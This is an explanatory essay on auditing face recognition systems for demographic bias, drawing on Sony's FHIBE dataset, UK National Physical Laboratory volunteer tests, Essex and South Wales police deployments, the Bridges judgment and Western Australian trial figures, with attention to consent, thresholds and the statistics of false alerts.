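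Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but fell short. Hutiri and Hoag report that younger people and people with African or Asian ancestry are over-represented. Nobody in the dataset is under 18 or over 75. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says that pictures of children would have made FHIBE more useful and diverse, but would have raised difficult questions about privacy and rights. FHIBE therefore has few or no faces from the age groups with the most false matches in NIST's tests.

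Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 intersectional groups. The median group has nine photographs, or roughly two people at about five photographs each. Some people are counted more than once, because anyone who listed two ancestries appears in both, and anyone who answered only "Africa" appears in every African subregion. Groups this small are useful for spotting a possible problem but give very weak estimates of an error rate. When Xiang and colleagues compared groups, they left out any with fewer than ten people.

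Even when a dataset has a balanced mix of people, the photographs can show some groups in different poses and settings from others. Julienne LaChance, a scientist on the project, recalled in Sony AI's account that vendors had met their targets for skin tone, but that the only people swimming or doing yoga were White, while the others stood in front of plain backgrounds. If software were tested on such pictures, errors caused by pose could look like errors caused by skin tone.

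### How consent makes the pictures easier

Xiang and colleagues measured the datasets' variety with the Vendi score, which roughly estimates how many completely different pictures would provide the same variety. FHIBE scored 70, well above the two Casual Conversations datasets (29 and 42) but below two web collections, COCO (86) and MIAP (151). On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on scraped photographs, probably because people in FHIBE are usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture.

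Consent is part of the reason these datasets differ from surveillance footage. People who choose which photographs to send tend to pick ones that show them clearly. Everyone pictured must sign a form, so FHIBE allows no more than two people per photograph and paints over anyone else. A camera in a railway station records crowds of people who are looking at their phones or have their faces half hidden.

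Requiring consent also affects who takes part. Vendors can recruit only people who are willing to put their faces in a public dataset. People hiding from a violent partner or a hostile government have good reason to refuse, though they still walk past cameras.

Some of the difference, however, comes from Sony AI's rules. It rejected most blurred pictures, required a camera of at least eight megapixels, and insisted that the head be visible in every photograph. If a test needs bad photographs, researchers can deliberately take them of consenting people. Sony AI did let participants send old photographs, some from 2011, taken before they knew about the project. This made the pictures more natural but also made it easier to submit somebody else's pictures.

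### Can pay make consent less free?

In FHIBE, 71.5% of the photographs come from countries the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The median participant earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage for the time the task was expected to take. Low pay would have exploited people in poor countries, but pay this high could lead someone who needs money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

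Participants were probably paid modest amounts. Sony AI spent an average of $10.75 per photograph, and the vendors had to cover their own costs out of that, so a participant who sent six photographs likely earned less than $65. That is still a lot of money for some people. The number of suspicious submissions suggests that the pay led some people to lie, so it may also have led others to skim the list of risks.

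Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, told Sony AI that participants knew their pictures would be public and still took part, which she saw as evidence that openness builds trust. But people who badly needed the money might have taken part without trusting Sony. Interviews would be better evidence, especially if interviewers asked participants whether they would have agreed for half the pay and what they thought a deepfake was.

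The best safeguard is that people who withdraw keep their pay. Someone who joined because the rent was due can leave a month later without repaying the money. Lower pay would not protect people in need, because someone desperate enough to take a bad risk for $60 might also take it for $10. It makes more sense to maintain the pay and reduce the risk, for instance by storing the photographs only on the tester's own computers. Sony instead published its photographs so that as many developers as possible could check their software.

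### Replacing people who withdraw

Participants can withdraw at any time and for any reason. Sony promises to act within 30 days, to tell every user to delete the old photograph, and to replace it if possible with a similar one, looking for the same pronouns, age group and ancestry. Jinru Xue, an engineer on the project, told Sony AI that she had worried about people withdrawing and "leaving us with nothing".

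Replacing people who leave also helps keep old and new results comparable. Raji and colleagues worried that removing anyone from CelebSET would make this harder. If 20 people, about 1% of the total, left FHIBE and 20 similar people replaced them, the average error rate per person could change by at most about one percentage point, and would probably change by far less. But in a group of two people, replacing one changes half the data, and small groups are also the least likely to have a suitable replacement in reserve.

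When someone leaves a face verification dataset, their replacement has to provide a set of photographs. Even a replacement of the same age and ancestry may be much easier or harder to recognise than the person who left.

Auditors could avoid most of these problems by recording the software's score for every pair of photographs. When someone withdraws, the auditors would delete that person's scores and compare the old and new software only on people who appear in both versions of the dataset. They would not need to keep any photographs, but the licence would have to allow auditors to keep the scores.

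In October 2026, Sony's *Website Terms of Use* ended all earlier licences to the FHIBE dataset and required users to delete their copies. The dataset is now available only through Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform backed by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation. The platform authenticates users and binds them by contract. An auditor who tested a product on the original files without saving detailed scores may be unable to reproduce the result if the photographs have since changed.

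Users may not delete their copies. Sony has kept a list of who downloaded FHIBE but does not track what they do with it. Microsoft lost track of a copy of Diversity in Faces despite IBM's terms. FHIBE participants had to accept that withdrawing would not undo anything others had already made from their data.

### Who is allowed to use it

Xiang told AIhub in December 2025 that several teams at Sony had used FHIBE to check their models and that many institutions had downloaded it. That shows demand for such a dataset, but institutions may download it without carrying out an audit, and companies do not have to publish the problems they find in their own products.

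Xiang also hopes that policymakers will use FHIBE to audit AI models. Yet the datasheet prohibits using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, as well as certain high-risk applications in areas such as immigration and employment. There is a good reason for the ban: someone may be happy to help make a phone camera fairer but not want to help the police recognise people, and participants would have little control over how a force used the results. But the ban also rules out audits by people trying to protect the public from wrongful arrests. For example, a campaigner who suspects that police software misidentifies Black women cannot use FHIBE's photographs to test it.

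## Volunteer tests of particular systems

Sony bans the use of FHIBE in police work, but British police forces have commissioned their own tests with volunteers. A live system is hard to test without them, because officers can check the alerts it raises but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting one off. Testers can also count these misses if they send volunteers through the crowd and log when each one passes the camera.

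The most important of these tests began in 2021 with a Home Office grant for the National Physical Laboratory to evaluate the software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The laboratory has since tested three other products on the same faces.

### Ten walks past the camera

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how the laboratory collected its data. In July and August 2022 the two forces ran live face recognition on five days, three of them in Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. The laboratory sent about 400 volunteers into the crowds. Most came from agencies that supply acting extras, and the rest were police cadets aged 12 to 18. (The 2023 report counts 405 people and the later ones 401.)

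Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned the badge after each pass. The instructions were to walk normally and not look down at a phone. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did on bright summer days. In total, they made about 4,000 passes. Staff also photographed the volunteers indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers took selfies, for a total of about 3,900 still pictures.

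The police kept the volunteers off their real watchlists because the alerts would have interrupted the operation. Instead, the laboratory saved the video and later ran the software on it twice. One run included the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to count correct identifications, and the other left them out, to count false ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) calls this black-box testing because the laboratory measured the software's output without examining how the software produced it.

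Of the volunteers, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, about 170 as White, and 24 as mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory left the last group out of its analysis to get larger numbers in the other three, so its reports give no error rates for them. The label "Asian" covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people. With 98 Asian volunteers, the test could not show whether software has particular trouble with East Asian faces, a problem NIST found in many algorithms.

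Extras who follow instructions are probably easier to recognise than the people the police are looking for. Mansfield notes that some people in the real crowd hide their faces, on purpose or by accident, and that the test covered only faces the system could process. The system therefore likely recognised a larger share of people in the test than it would in ordinary use.

### The people nobody asked

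The volunteers' consent covered further tests of face recognition for policing. According to the National Physical Laboratory, the Metropolitan Police keeps a list linking the volunteers' names to their images so that they can exercise their data rights. The cadets' consent is less convincing than the extras', because a 12-year-old in a police youth organisation may not feel free to refuse the police.

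None of the laboratory's four reports mentions anyone asking the roughly 116,000 people in the custody photographs for permission, so probably nobody did.

Some of the volunteers were also in the custody files. Mansfield reports that the laboratory checked six suspiciously close matches between volunteers and custody photographs, and removed four people from the custody set. Otherwise the laboratory could have counted a correct recognition of a volunteer as an error. The overlap would also have made it harder to delete the data of a volunteer who withdrew. The report mentions no way for the other custody subjects to withdraw.

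The passers-by did not agree to take part either. The laboratory estimates that about 132,000 people walked towards the cameras over the five days. They appear in the saved video, and each time the laboratory replayed it, the software compared their faces with the custody photographs. The laboratory discarded the resulting matches because it could not tell which were right. It holds no names for anyone in the crowd. But it was still using the footage for a report published in 2026, whereas Essex Police normally keeps the CCTV footage from its own deployments for up to 31 days.

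A test with about 400 consenting participants therefore also used the faces of perhaps a quarter of a million other people. The crowd made the test more realistic. The software recognised 91% of volunteers when the street was quieter but 85% when it was busy, partly because taller people hid shorter ones.

### Why the laboratory balanced the database

False matches are rare, so a test needs either many passes or a large watchlist to produce enough of them. The Metropolitan Police had never used a live watchlist of more than 10,000 photographs. With a list of that size, 4,000 passes would have produced fewer than one false match at the default threshold. With 178,000 photographs, they produced 12. To get 12 with the smaller list, the laboratory would have needed about 18 times as many passes, or more than 7,000 volunteers. The larger list avoided the need to recruit thousands more volunteers,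 but it used custody photographs of people who had not been asked for their consent.

The laboratory chose equal numbers of photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups, because software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity. If the database had contained few women, the software would have had few chances to wrongly match a woman and would have looked safer for women than it was.

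No police force uses a balanced watchlist, however, so Mansfield also estimated what would happen with realistic ones. For volunteers of a given group, the calculation starts with the average number of false candidates that a search returned from each of the six groups in the database. It then scales each number to the size of that group on the real watchlist and adds up the results:

expected false candidates = Σ *S*_g × *n*_g / 30,000

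Here *S*_g is the average number of false candidates from group *g* in the test, and *n*_g is the number of photographs of that group on the real watchlist. When false matches are rare, the total nearly equals the FPIR.

The table shows false candidates per 100,000 searches for two hypothetical watchlists, each with the same mix of people as the force's arrests. The threshold is 0.56, which is looser than the default of 0.60.

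| Person in the probe image | London, 10,000 photographs | South Wales, 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 8 | 1.2 |
| Asian men | 98 | 1.5 |
| Black women | 109 | 0.8 |
| Black men | 93 | 1.2 |
| White women | 4 | 0.7 |
| White men | 17 | 3.1 |

Black women have the highest rate with the London list and White men with the South Wales list, although the software and the volunteers are the same. The South Wales list is shorter, which lowers every group's rate tenfold. The rate for Black women falls by a further factor of more than ten because the list would contain so few of them. The smallest figures are based on very few matches, and the laboratory does not give estimates below 1 in 100,000. Still, a force that relied on London's results would have a poor idea of whom its own system was likely to misidentify.

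### Seven people wrongly matched

The first product the laboratory tested was NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. At the default threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. The next table shows how many volunteers it wrongly matched with someone in the custody photographs.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
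| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The row for 0.60 uses adjusted settings for finding faces in the video. With the original settings, the software wrongly matched two Asian and four Black people.

Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.60, called the system equitable at that threshold and above, and recommended that police stay in that range. Peter Fussey, an academic who studies police surveillance, objected that seven people are too few to show an absence of bias.

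The arithmetic supports him. Black people made 29% of the passes, so if the software treated everyone alike, about two of the seven people it wrongly matched should have been Black. If it wrongly matched Black people at twice the rate of everyone else, about three should have been. The actual number was three, but the test can hardly distinguish between these two possibilities, so it cannot rule out a doubled risk.

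None of the seven people falsely matched was White, which is also some reason to suspect bias. White people made 45% of the passes, so if false matches were random, the chance of this result would be about 1.5%. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the comparison was chosen after the result was known. But the results at looser thresholds also suggest bias. At 0.56, the software wrongly matched 20% of the Black volunteers and 2% of the White ones, a statistically significant difference. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone, but seems unlikely to make the software fair.

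Part of the problem is that the laboratory calls a system "equitable" if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, so the fewer people a tester recruits, the easier it is to pass. In the results for correct identifications, NeoFace recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off, so the system passed. Yet the margin of error on the seven-point gap is about seven points either way, so the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 14 points. It would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the test to show that the true gap is smaller.

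The laboratory also holds that a difference does not matter if it has virtually no effect in practice, which is a stronger defence of NeoFace. With a watchlist of 10,000, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by at a threshold of 0.60, and 1 in 25,000 at 0.62. The police can reasonably claim that false alerts are rare at these settings, but not that the test showed them to be evenly shared. Getting 30 wrongly matched people at 0.60 would take about 1,700 volunteers, more than four times as many as the laboratory recruited.

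### What a street test can confuse

The software recognised 84% of volunteers aged 20 or under and 93% of those over 42. Most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who all came on 16 July, the busiest day. On that day the software recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people. Mansfield attributes the lower rate for young people to a combination of age, height and crowding, but their effects can't be separated using these data. Recruiting the right number of people from each group isn't enough if one group comes on a different day from the others.

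In Cardiff, the cameras failed when the temperature reached 33 °C. The police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and the recognition rate dropped. The laboratory later restored the earlier accuracy by changing the software's settings and running the video again. This is reasonable for comparing groups of people, but it means the published figures describe the corrected system rather than the one the officers used that afternoon.

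### Other software, the same faces

The laboratory also ran searches with the volunteers' still photographs, the way police search for an unknown suspect. NeoFace ranked the right person first in every search. In October 2025 the laboratory reported on two more products tested on these pictures. One is the Police National Database software, made by the German company Cognitec. At a threshold of 0.80, it falsely matched Black and Asian people far more often than White people.

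The other came from the French company Idemia, and the Home Office plans to use it in a new matching service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051. At any threshold between the two, the software finds everyone and falsely matches no one, so there is no difference between groups to measure. Both companies' software searched the same photographs, so the difference in results comes from the software, and Cognitec's false matches of Black and Asian people were avoidable.

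Idemia's perfect result has limits. If each of the 60 Black women counts as one trial, their true error rate could be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Gaps between groups also reappear outside the ideal range of thresholds. At a threshold of 2,010, low enough to give an overall FPIR of 5%, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences between ethnic and gender groups were not statistically significant. At 7,727, high enough to miss 5% of people, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a significant difference. The software's scores therefore vary between groups, but with these photographs the scores for correct and false matches are far enough apart that the variation does not matter within the ideal range.

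They might matter with worse photographs. If blur or bad light lowered the scores for correct matches until they overlapped with the scores for false ones, no threshold would avoid both kinds of error. The test pictures were good because the photographers generally retook any that came out badly. The volunteers' pictures were also taken at most a day or two apart, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Mansfield acknowledges both points. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a search would work when it starts with a poor still from a shop camera.

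Using one collection for four products was good for privacy, because the volunteers had agreed to further tests and the later ones needed no new faces. Idemia also supplied a program that the laboratory could run itself, so it didn't need to send the company the photographs. But any peculiarities of the volunteers carry over from test to test. With NeoFace, for example, the laboratory could not find out why one volunteer had high scores against five different people in the custody files, and one person like that can change the result in a group of 60.

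### Who ends up on the candidate list

The National Physical Laboratory also examined whose photographs Cognitec's software wrongly ranked first, because a false match could make those people suspects. It calculated this for three mixes of people in the probe images: equal numbers from each of the six groups, the mix in the census, and the mix in police arrests. The database stayed balanced in all three calculations.

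The laboratory published the results as percentages of the wrong candidates. Combined with how often a search returned any candidate, these percentages give the approximate number of wrong top-ranked candidates per 1,000 searches for people not in the database.

| People searched for | Black women, no threshold | Black women, threshold 0.70 | White men, no threshold | White men, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
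| Equal numbers | 200 | 126 | 130 | 14 |
| Census mix | 50 | 23 | 300 | 24 |
| Arrest mix | 40 | 12 | 470 | 38 |

With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, each group accounts for between 13% and 20% of the wrong candidates, so algorithmic bias makes only a modest difference. When the searches follow the arrest mix instead, the share of White men rises from 13% to 47%. This result is the clearest support for the laboratory's conclusion that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than algorithmic bias.

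Bias matters much more at a threshold of 0.70, where Black women in the equal mix are wrongly listed nine times as often as White men. This threshold worsens the imbalance but reduces wrong listings for both groups. Someone who looked only at percentages might therefore reject a change that protects both groups.

Because the database has equal numbers of photographs from each group, the table also shows the relative risk to each person on file. In the equal mix, a Black woman on file is nine times as likely as a White man to be wrongly matched. In the arrest mix, she is about a third as likely as he is, because the police would rarely search for anyone who looks like her. But when they do search for a Black woman, the chance of a wrong result is the same in both mixes.

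Weighting by arrests also takes police decisions as given. At the 0.70 threshold, the software wrongly lists about 8 Black men per 1,000 searches with the census mix and about 21 with the arrest mix. If police arrest Black men more readily than others, they will also expose more of them to false matches, and balancing the test data better cannot correct that. The mixes are also hypothetical, because the people police arrest are not necessarily the people in the pictures they search with.

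### Two tests of the system in Essex

Essex Police began using live face recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force promised in its impact assessment to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives equal between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, NeoFace. That test gave the force no evidence about Corsight's software, which gives scores on a different scale and which Essex was using with a threshold of 55.

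The force then commissioned two tests of the Corsight software, both published in March 2026. In the first, University of Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey had actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the system was running. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. It also identified men more often than women. In the second, the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on its 2022 video and found no significant difference.

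| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Images | Live cameras in Chelmsford | Saved video from London and Cardiff |
| Correct identifications at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Difference between ethnic groups | Significant | Not significant |
| People wrongly matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

For someone on a police watchlist, being easier to recognise is a disadvantage. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black.

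### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests disagree less than the headlines suggest. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, too, the software was best at recognising Black men (94.3%) and worst at recognising White men (86.5%). The laboratory tested for any difference among all six groups of ethnicity and sex and found that chance could explain the variation, but that kind of test can miss a large gap between two of the groups. The report's standard errors suggest that a gap this large between Black men and White men would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Multiplying that figure by 15, because these two groups are the most extreme of 15 possible pairs, still gives less than 4%. A test planned to compare only Black men with White men would probably have found a significant difference.

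Part of that gap may come from differences in test conditions rather than the software. More Black volunteers took part on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the other days, and the software recognised 93% of volunteers there, compared with 84% on the worst day in Oxford Street. The laboratory notes that this contributed to the differences between groups.

The difference in overall accuracy is a better explanation than sample size for why Cambridge found a significant difference and the laboratory did not. The laboratory had more than twice as many volunteers, so sample size does not explain it. Suppose the software scores one group higher than another by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve. In a hard test, where it recognises 50% of the second group, it will recognise about 58% of the first. In an easier test, where it recognises 89% of the second group, it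 will recognise about 92% of the first. The same bias therefore produces a gap of about eight points in the hard test and three in the easier one. For Black and White volunteers as a whole, the laboratory measured a gap of 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error of about four.

The laboratory's test was easy in some respects. Staff took the watchlist photographs on the same day as the video, and the weather was bright. The video also came from other forces' cameras. The test is still a good way to compare Corsight with NEC, because both companies' software processed video of the same walks. NEC's NeoFace recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of Black men, and Corsight's software recognised 88% and 94%. For a decision about Essex, I would give more weight to the Cambridge researchers' result, because they tested the system that Essex Police uses, on a street where the force uses it.

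Neither test is much use for comparing false matches at the threshold Essex uses. If a quarter of the participants are Black, the chance that at least four of six wrongly matched people would be Black is about 4%, which is consistent with the Cambridge report's statement that chance alone was an unlikely explanation. The published rates from the laboratory's test imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55, with an alert on half of her ten walks. Looser thresholds produced enough false alerts to show a clear pattern. At 50, the FPIR was 2.67% for Black women, and no White volunteer had a false match.

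### How the force responded

Essex Police received the Cambridge results first and stopped using the system while it waited for the laboratory's results, which arrived three months later. The pause became public in March 2026 through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* explains that the force asked the supplier to improve the software and took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, and a local data ethics committee.

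The force had to choose between two kinds of fairness. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. A lower threshold may narrow the gap in correct identifications among people on the watchlist, because the software would find more people from the groups it tends to miss. But it also produces more false alerts, which would mostly affect passers-by, and the laboratory's results suggest that these alerts would fall mainly on Black people.

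Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 or above 55. He said that 51 was possible, but that finding 1.7% more people might not be worth a 0.23% increase in false alerts. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the test's watchlist of 180,000 photographs. The lists that Essex published for its 2026 deployments had about 1,900 to 2,600. If false alerts are proportional to the size of the list, as the laboratory assumed, the increase in Essex would be roughly one-eightieth as large, or about one extra false alert for every 35,000 faces. A lower threshold would therefore have added far fewer false alerts than the advice implied, although most of them would probably still have involved Black women.

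The force kept the threshold at 55. It is confident that this setting is equitable, and says neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge finding that four of the six people wrongly matched were Black. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's official review of how the system affects different groups, also states that Cambridge found performance at 55 equitable, but according to the force's website, Cambridge suggested a lower threshold.

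The ethics committee had given the force better advice, telling it not to ignore either study and suggesting that the two teams be brought together to work out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Essex Police says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its account of the two tests does not explain the difference in results.

The force later resumed its deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 173 alerts from 353,000 attempted matches over 22 deployments. The lack of false matches is reassuring, but it doesn't answer the question raised by the Cambridge test, because nobody knows who on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, or whether most of them were White.

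## Records of systems in use

Records of a deployed system cover the people it affects, in real lighting and weather. Police camera records count everyone who walks past, including people who would never volunteer for a test. An auditor with such records would not need to recruit actors or reweight results to match a census. Yet the records seldom yield an error rate for any group, because police may know the ethnicity of the people their system wrongly flagged but not of everyone it scanned.

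### Why a count of false alerts is not a rate

A group's false alert rate is the number of false alerts for its members divided by the number of its members scanned, excluding the few who are on the watchlist. Officers review each alert, so police can count the false ones for each group. But they don't know how many members of each group were scanned, because the software deletes non-matching faces immediately and nobody records those people's ethnicity.

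Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people and produce ten false alerts, six for Black people and four for White people. The table shows what those alerts would mean in three invented crowds.

| People scanned | False alerts per 10,000 Black people | False alerts per 10,000 White people |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 Black, 40,000 White | 1 | 1 |
| 20,000 Black, 80,000 White | 3 | 0.5 |
| 80,000 Black, 20,000 White | 0.75 | 2 |

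The false alert rates are equal in the first crowd. In the second, a Black passer-by is six times as likely as a White one to set off a false alert, and in the third, White people have the higher rate. If a force publishes only the six and the four, any of these cases remains possible.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its use of live face recognition. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. It immediately deleted the face data of anyone who did not match, but kept the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned never knew about it.

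The force's evidence of fairness came from Dominic Edgell, a police constable who had reviewed about a year of deployments. The system had produced 290 alerts in that time, 82 of them right and 208 wrong. Edgell classed 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

That leaves only about three false alerts for everyone else. Their false alert rate was the same as White people's if they made up 1.5% of the crowd, but only about a fifth as high if they made up 7%, perhaps because few people who looked like them were on the watchlist. The judges said that to check for bias, the force would have to know the race and sex of everyone the cameras had captured. The force's barrister replied that this was impossible, because deleting the data was a privacy safeguard. The court accepted that, but held that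 the software might still have a built-in bias and that somebody needed to test it.

Edgell's figures for men and women have a different flaw. False alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women, but these shares depend on how many wanted men and women happened to walk past. Many of the women's false alerts also involved just two people on the watchlist. The manufacturer uses the term "lamb" for someone whose features are so generic that the software matches them with many other people. This problem lay in the reference database, so knowing how many women were in the crowd would not have exposed it.

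Bridges won on three grounds. One was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes. The judges described it as a duty about process, so a force can breach it even if its software later turns out to be fair. South Wales Police could not rely on the absence of evidence of bias, since it had never looked for any. Having officers check every match was not enough either, because people also misidentify strangers. The manufacturer, NEC, had given assurances about the variety of its training data but would not release the details, and the court held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on those assurances.

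The court left the deletion in place and did not tell the force to start recording the ethnicity of passers-by. It expected forces to find out about bias by other means, such as independent verification. The National Physical Laboratory later ran such a check when it tested NEC's software on volunteers. In effect, deleting the faces of half a million passers-by shifted the loss of privacy from an audit to a much smaller group, most of whom could refuse to volunteer, and to the people in the custody photographs, who had no choice.

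### Eight out of ten in London

The Metropolitan Police reports the ethnicity of people it wrongly flags. In its annual report of October 2025, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The cameras had scanned more than three million faces. The force called the sample very small and said any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant.

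Whether that is right depends on the racial makeup of the crowd scanned. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black, and false alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be about 1 in 2,400. That chance would reach the conventional 5% threshold only if Black people made up about half of the crowd, which is far above their share of London's population. The force may put its cameras in places where the share is higher than average, but to dismiss the result as chance it would need evidence that the share was about half.

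A watchlist with many Black people on it would by itself produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, so the imbalance does not prove that the software is worse at telling Black people apart. The cause matters for deciding what to fix, although the effect on the person an officer stops is the same.

More recently, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. Both totals work out at roughly one false alert for every 250,000 to 300,000 faces. The face counts may exceed the number of people scanned, since a commuter who passes twice may be counted twice.

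A low false alert rate per face also does not show that a system is useful. Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that cameras in a British Transport Police pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. False alerts were therefore 100% of all alerts but occurred for 0.0003% of faces scanned, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police had presented as low.

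### 1.4 million faces in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live face recognition from June to October 2026. The WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final totals of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts, from 100 deployments at 43 locations. Interim figures covered 905,117 faces and eight incorrect alerts. The force made 122 arrests and approached 146 registered sex offenders.

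The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine mistaken alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing the nine by the total number of alerts gives 3%. The first figure is a shopper's chance of being picked out by mistake, and the second is the chance that an alert sent to an officer is wrong. Neither figure shows whether the risk was the same for Aboriginal and White shoppers.

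Police linked the first eight incorrect alerts to darker skin, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), which draws on a Yahoo News Australia report. The account is second-hand, and CaraComp has a commercial interest because it sells face comparison software. It also does not separate the three causes, and an error rate for people with darker skin cannot be calculated without knowing how many people in the crowd had darker skin.

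The force had planned for some of this. In its equality impact assessment of May 2026, it promised to monitor the ethnicity of people on the alert list (its name for a watchlist), of those who set off alerts and of those arrested. The same document requires officers to delete the face data of non-matching people immediately. The ethnic mix of the alert list would help to show whether a surplus of false alerts came from the list. But the plan does not include recording the ethnic mix of the crowd.

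The gap matters more in Perth than in London. The force there relies partly on the National Physical Laboratory's tests to choose its software and threshold, and those tests give no error rate for Aboriginal Australians. The trial could have provided the first real evidence of that rate.

### Wanted people who walk past unnoticed

Missed matches are not recorded, because the software deletes the face of anyone it fails to recognise. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports Sussex Police's claim that its system was "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts from 180,000 faces were correct. The records would look the same if the system had also failed to recognise another 61 people on the watchlist.

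A log with no alerts reveals little about a system's accuracy. An official log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, has an entry for three days at the port of Holyhead, where 2,038 faces from one camera were compared with a watchlist of 1,942. There were no alerts, so the log gives the incorrect alert rate as 0. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist took a ferry that week, or perhaps the system missed several people who did. By the rule of three, 2,038 independent faces without a false alert are also compatible with a false alert rate of up to about 1 in 680, which would produce many false alerts at a busy station. The log has columns for the threshold and the number of cameras, but none for ethnicity.

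Searches of stored photographs can also miss people without the user knowing. Computer Weekly reports that a Scottish review found a sizeable portion of custody images could not be searched with the national software, so people on file might go undetected. Police Scotland blamed a software fault that saved the pictures too small. When a search finds nobody, a detective cannot tell whether the suspect is missing from the database or is there in a photograph too poor to use.

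### Whom officers choose to scan

One kind of police record counts people by ethnicity before any error occurs. Officers in South Wales can use a smartphone to photograph someone and compare the face with custody photographs and other databases. In 2025 they scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of residents, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

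Ethnic minority residents were therefore about four times as likely as White residents to be scanned. Ethnic minorities account for only 11% of arrests in the area, and relative to arrests they were still scanned about two and a half times as often as White people. Police might prefer this comparison, because most scans follow a suspicion of some kind. With only 271 scans, the 24% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which is not enough to close the gap.

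South Wales Police acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach. It added that the number of scans was small and that each scan depended on the circumstances officers faced.

These figures measure the officers' choices, not the software's errors. But even if the software wrongly matched every group at the same rate, a group scanned four times as often per resident would have four times as many false matches per resident.

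An auditor could in principle calculate error rates from these records, because the force knows how many people it scanned in each group. But only about 65 of the people scanned came from ethnic minorities, which is too few for a precise estimate. Even if the software had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate for ethnic minorities could be as high as 4.6%.

### A higher threshold, briefly

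Police can also misread their own records when deciding how to run a system. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found bias in the Police National Database software. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained of losing leads, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

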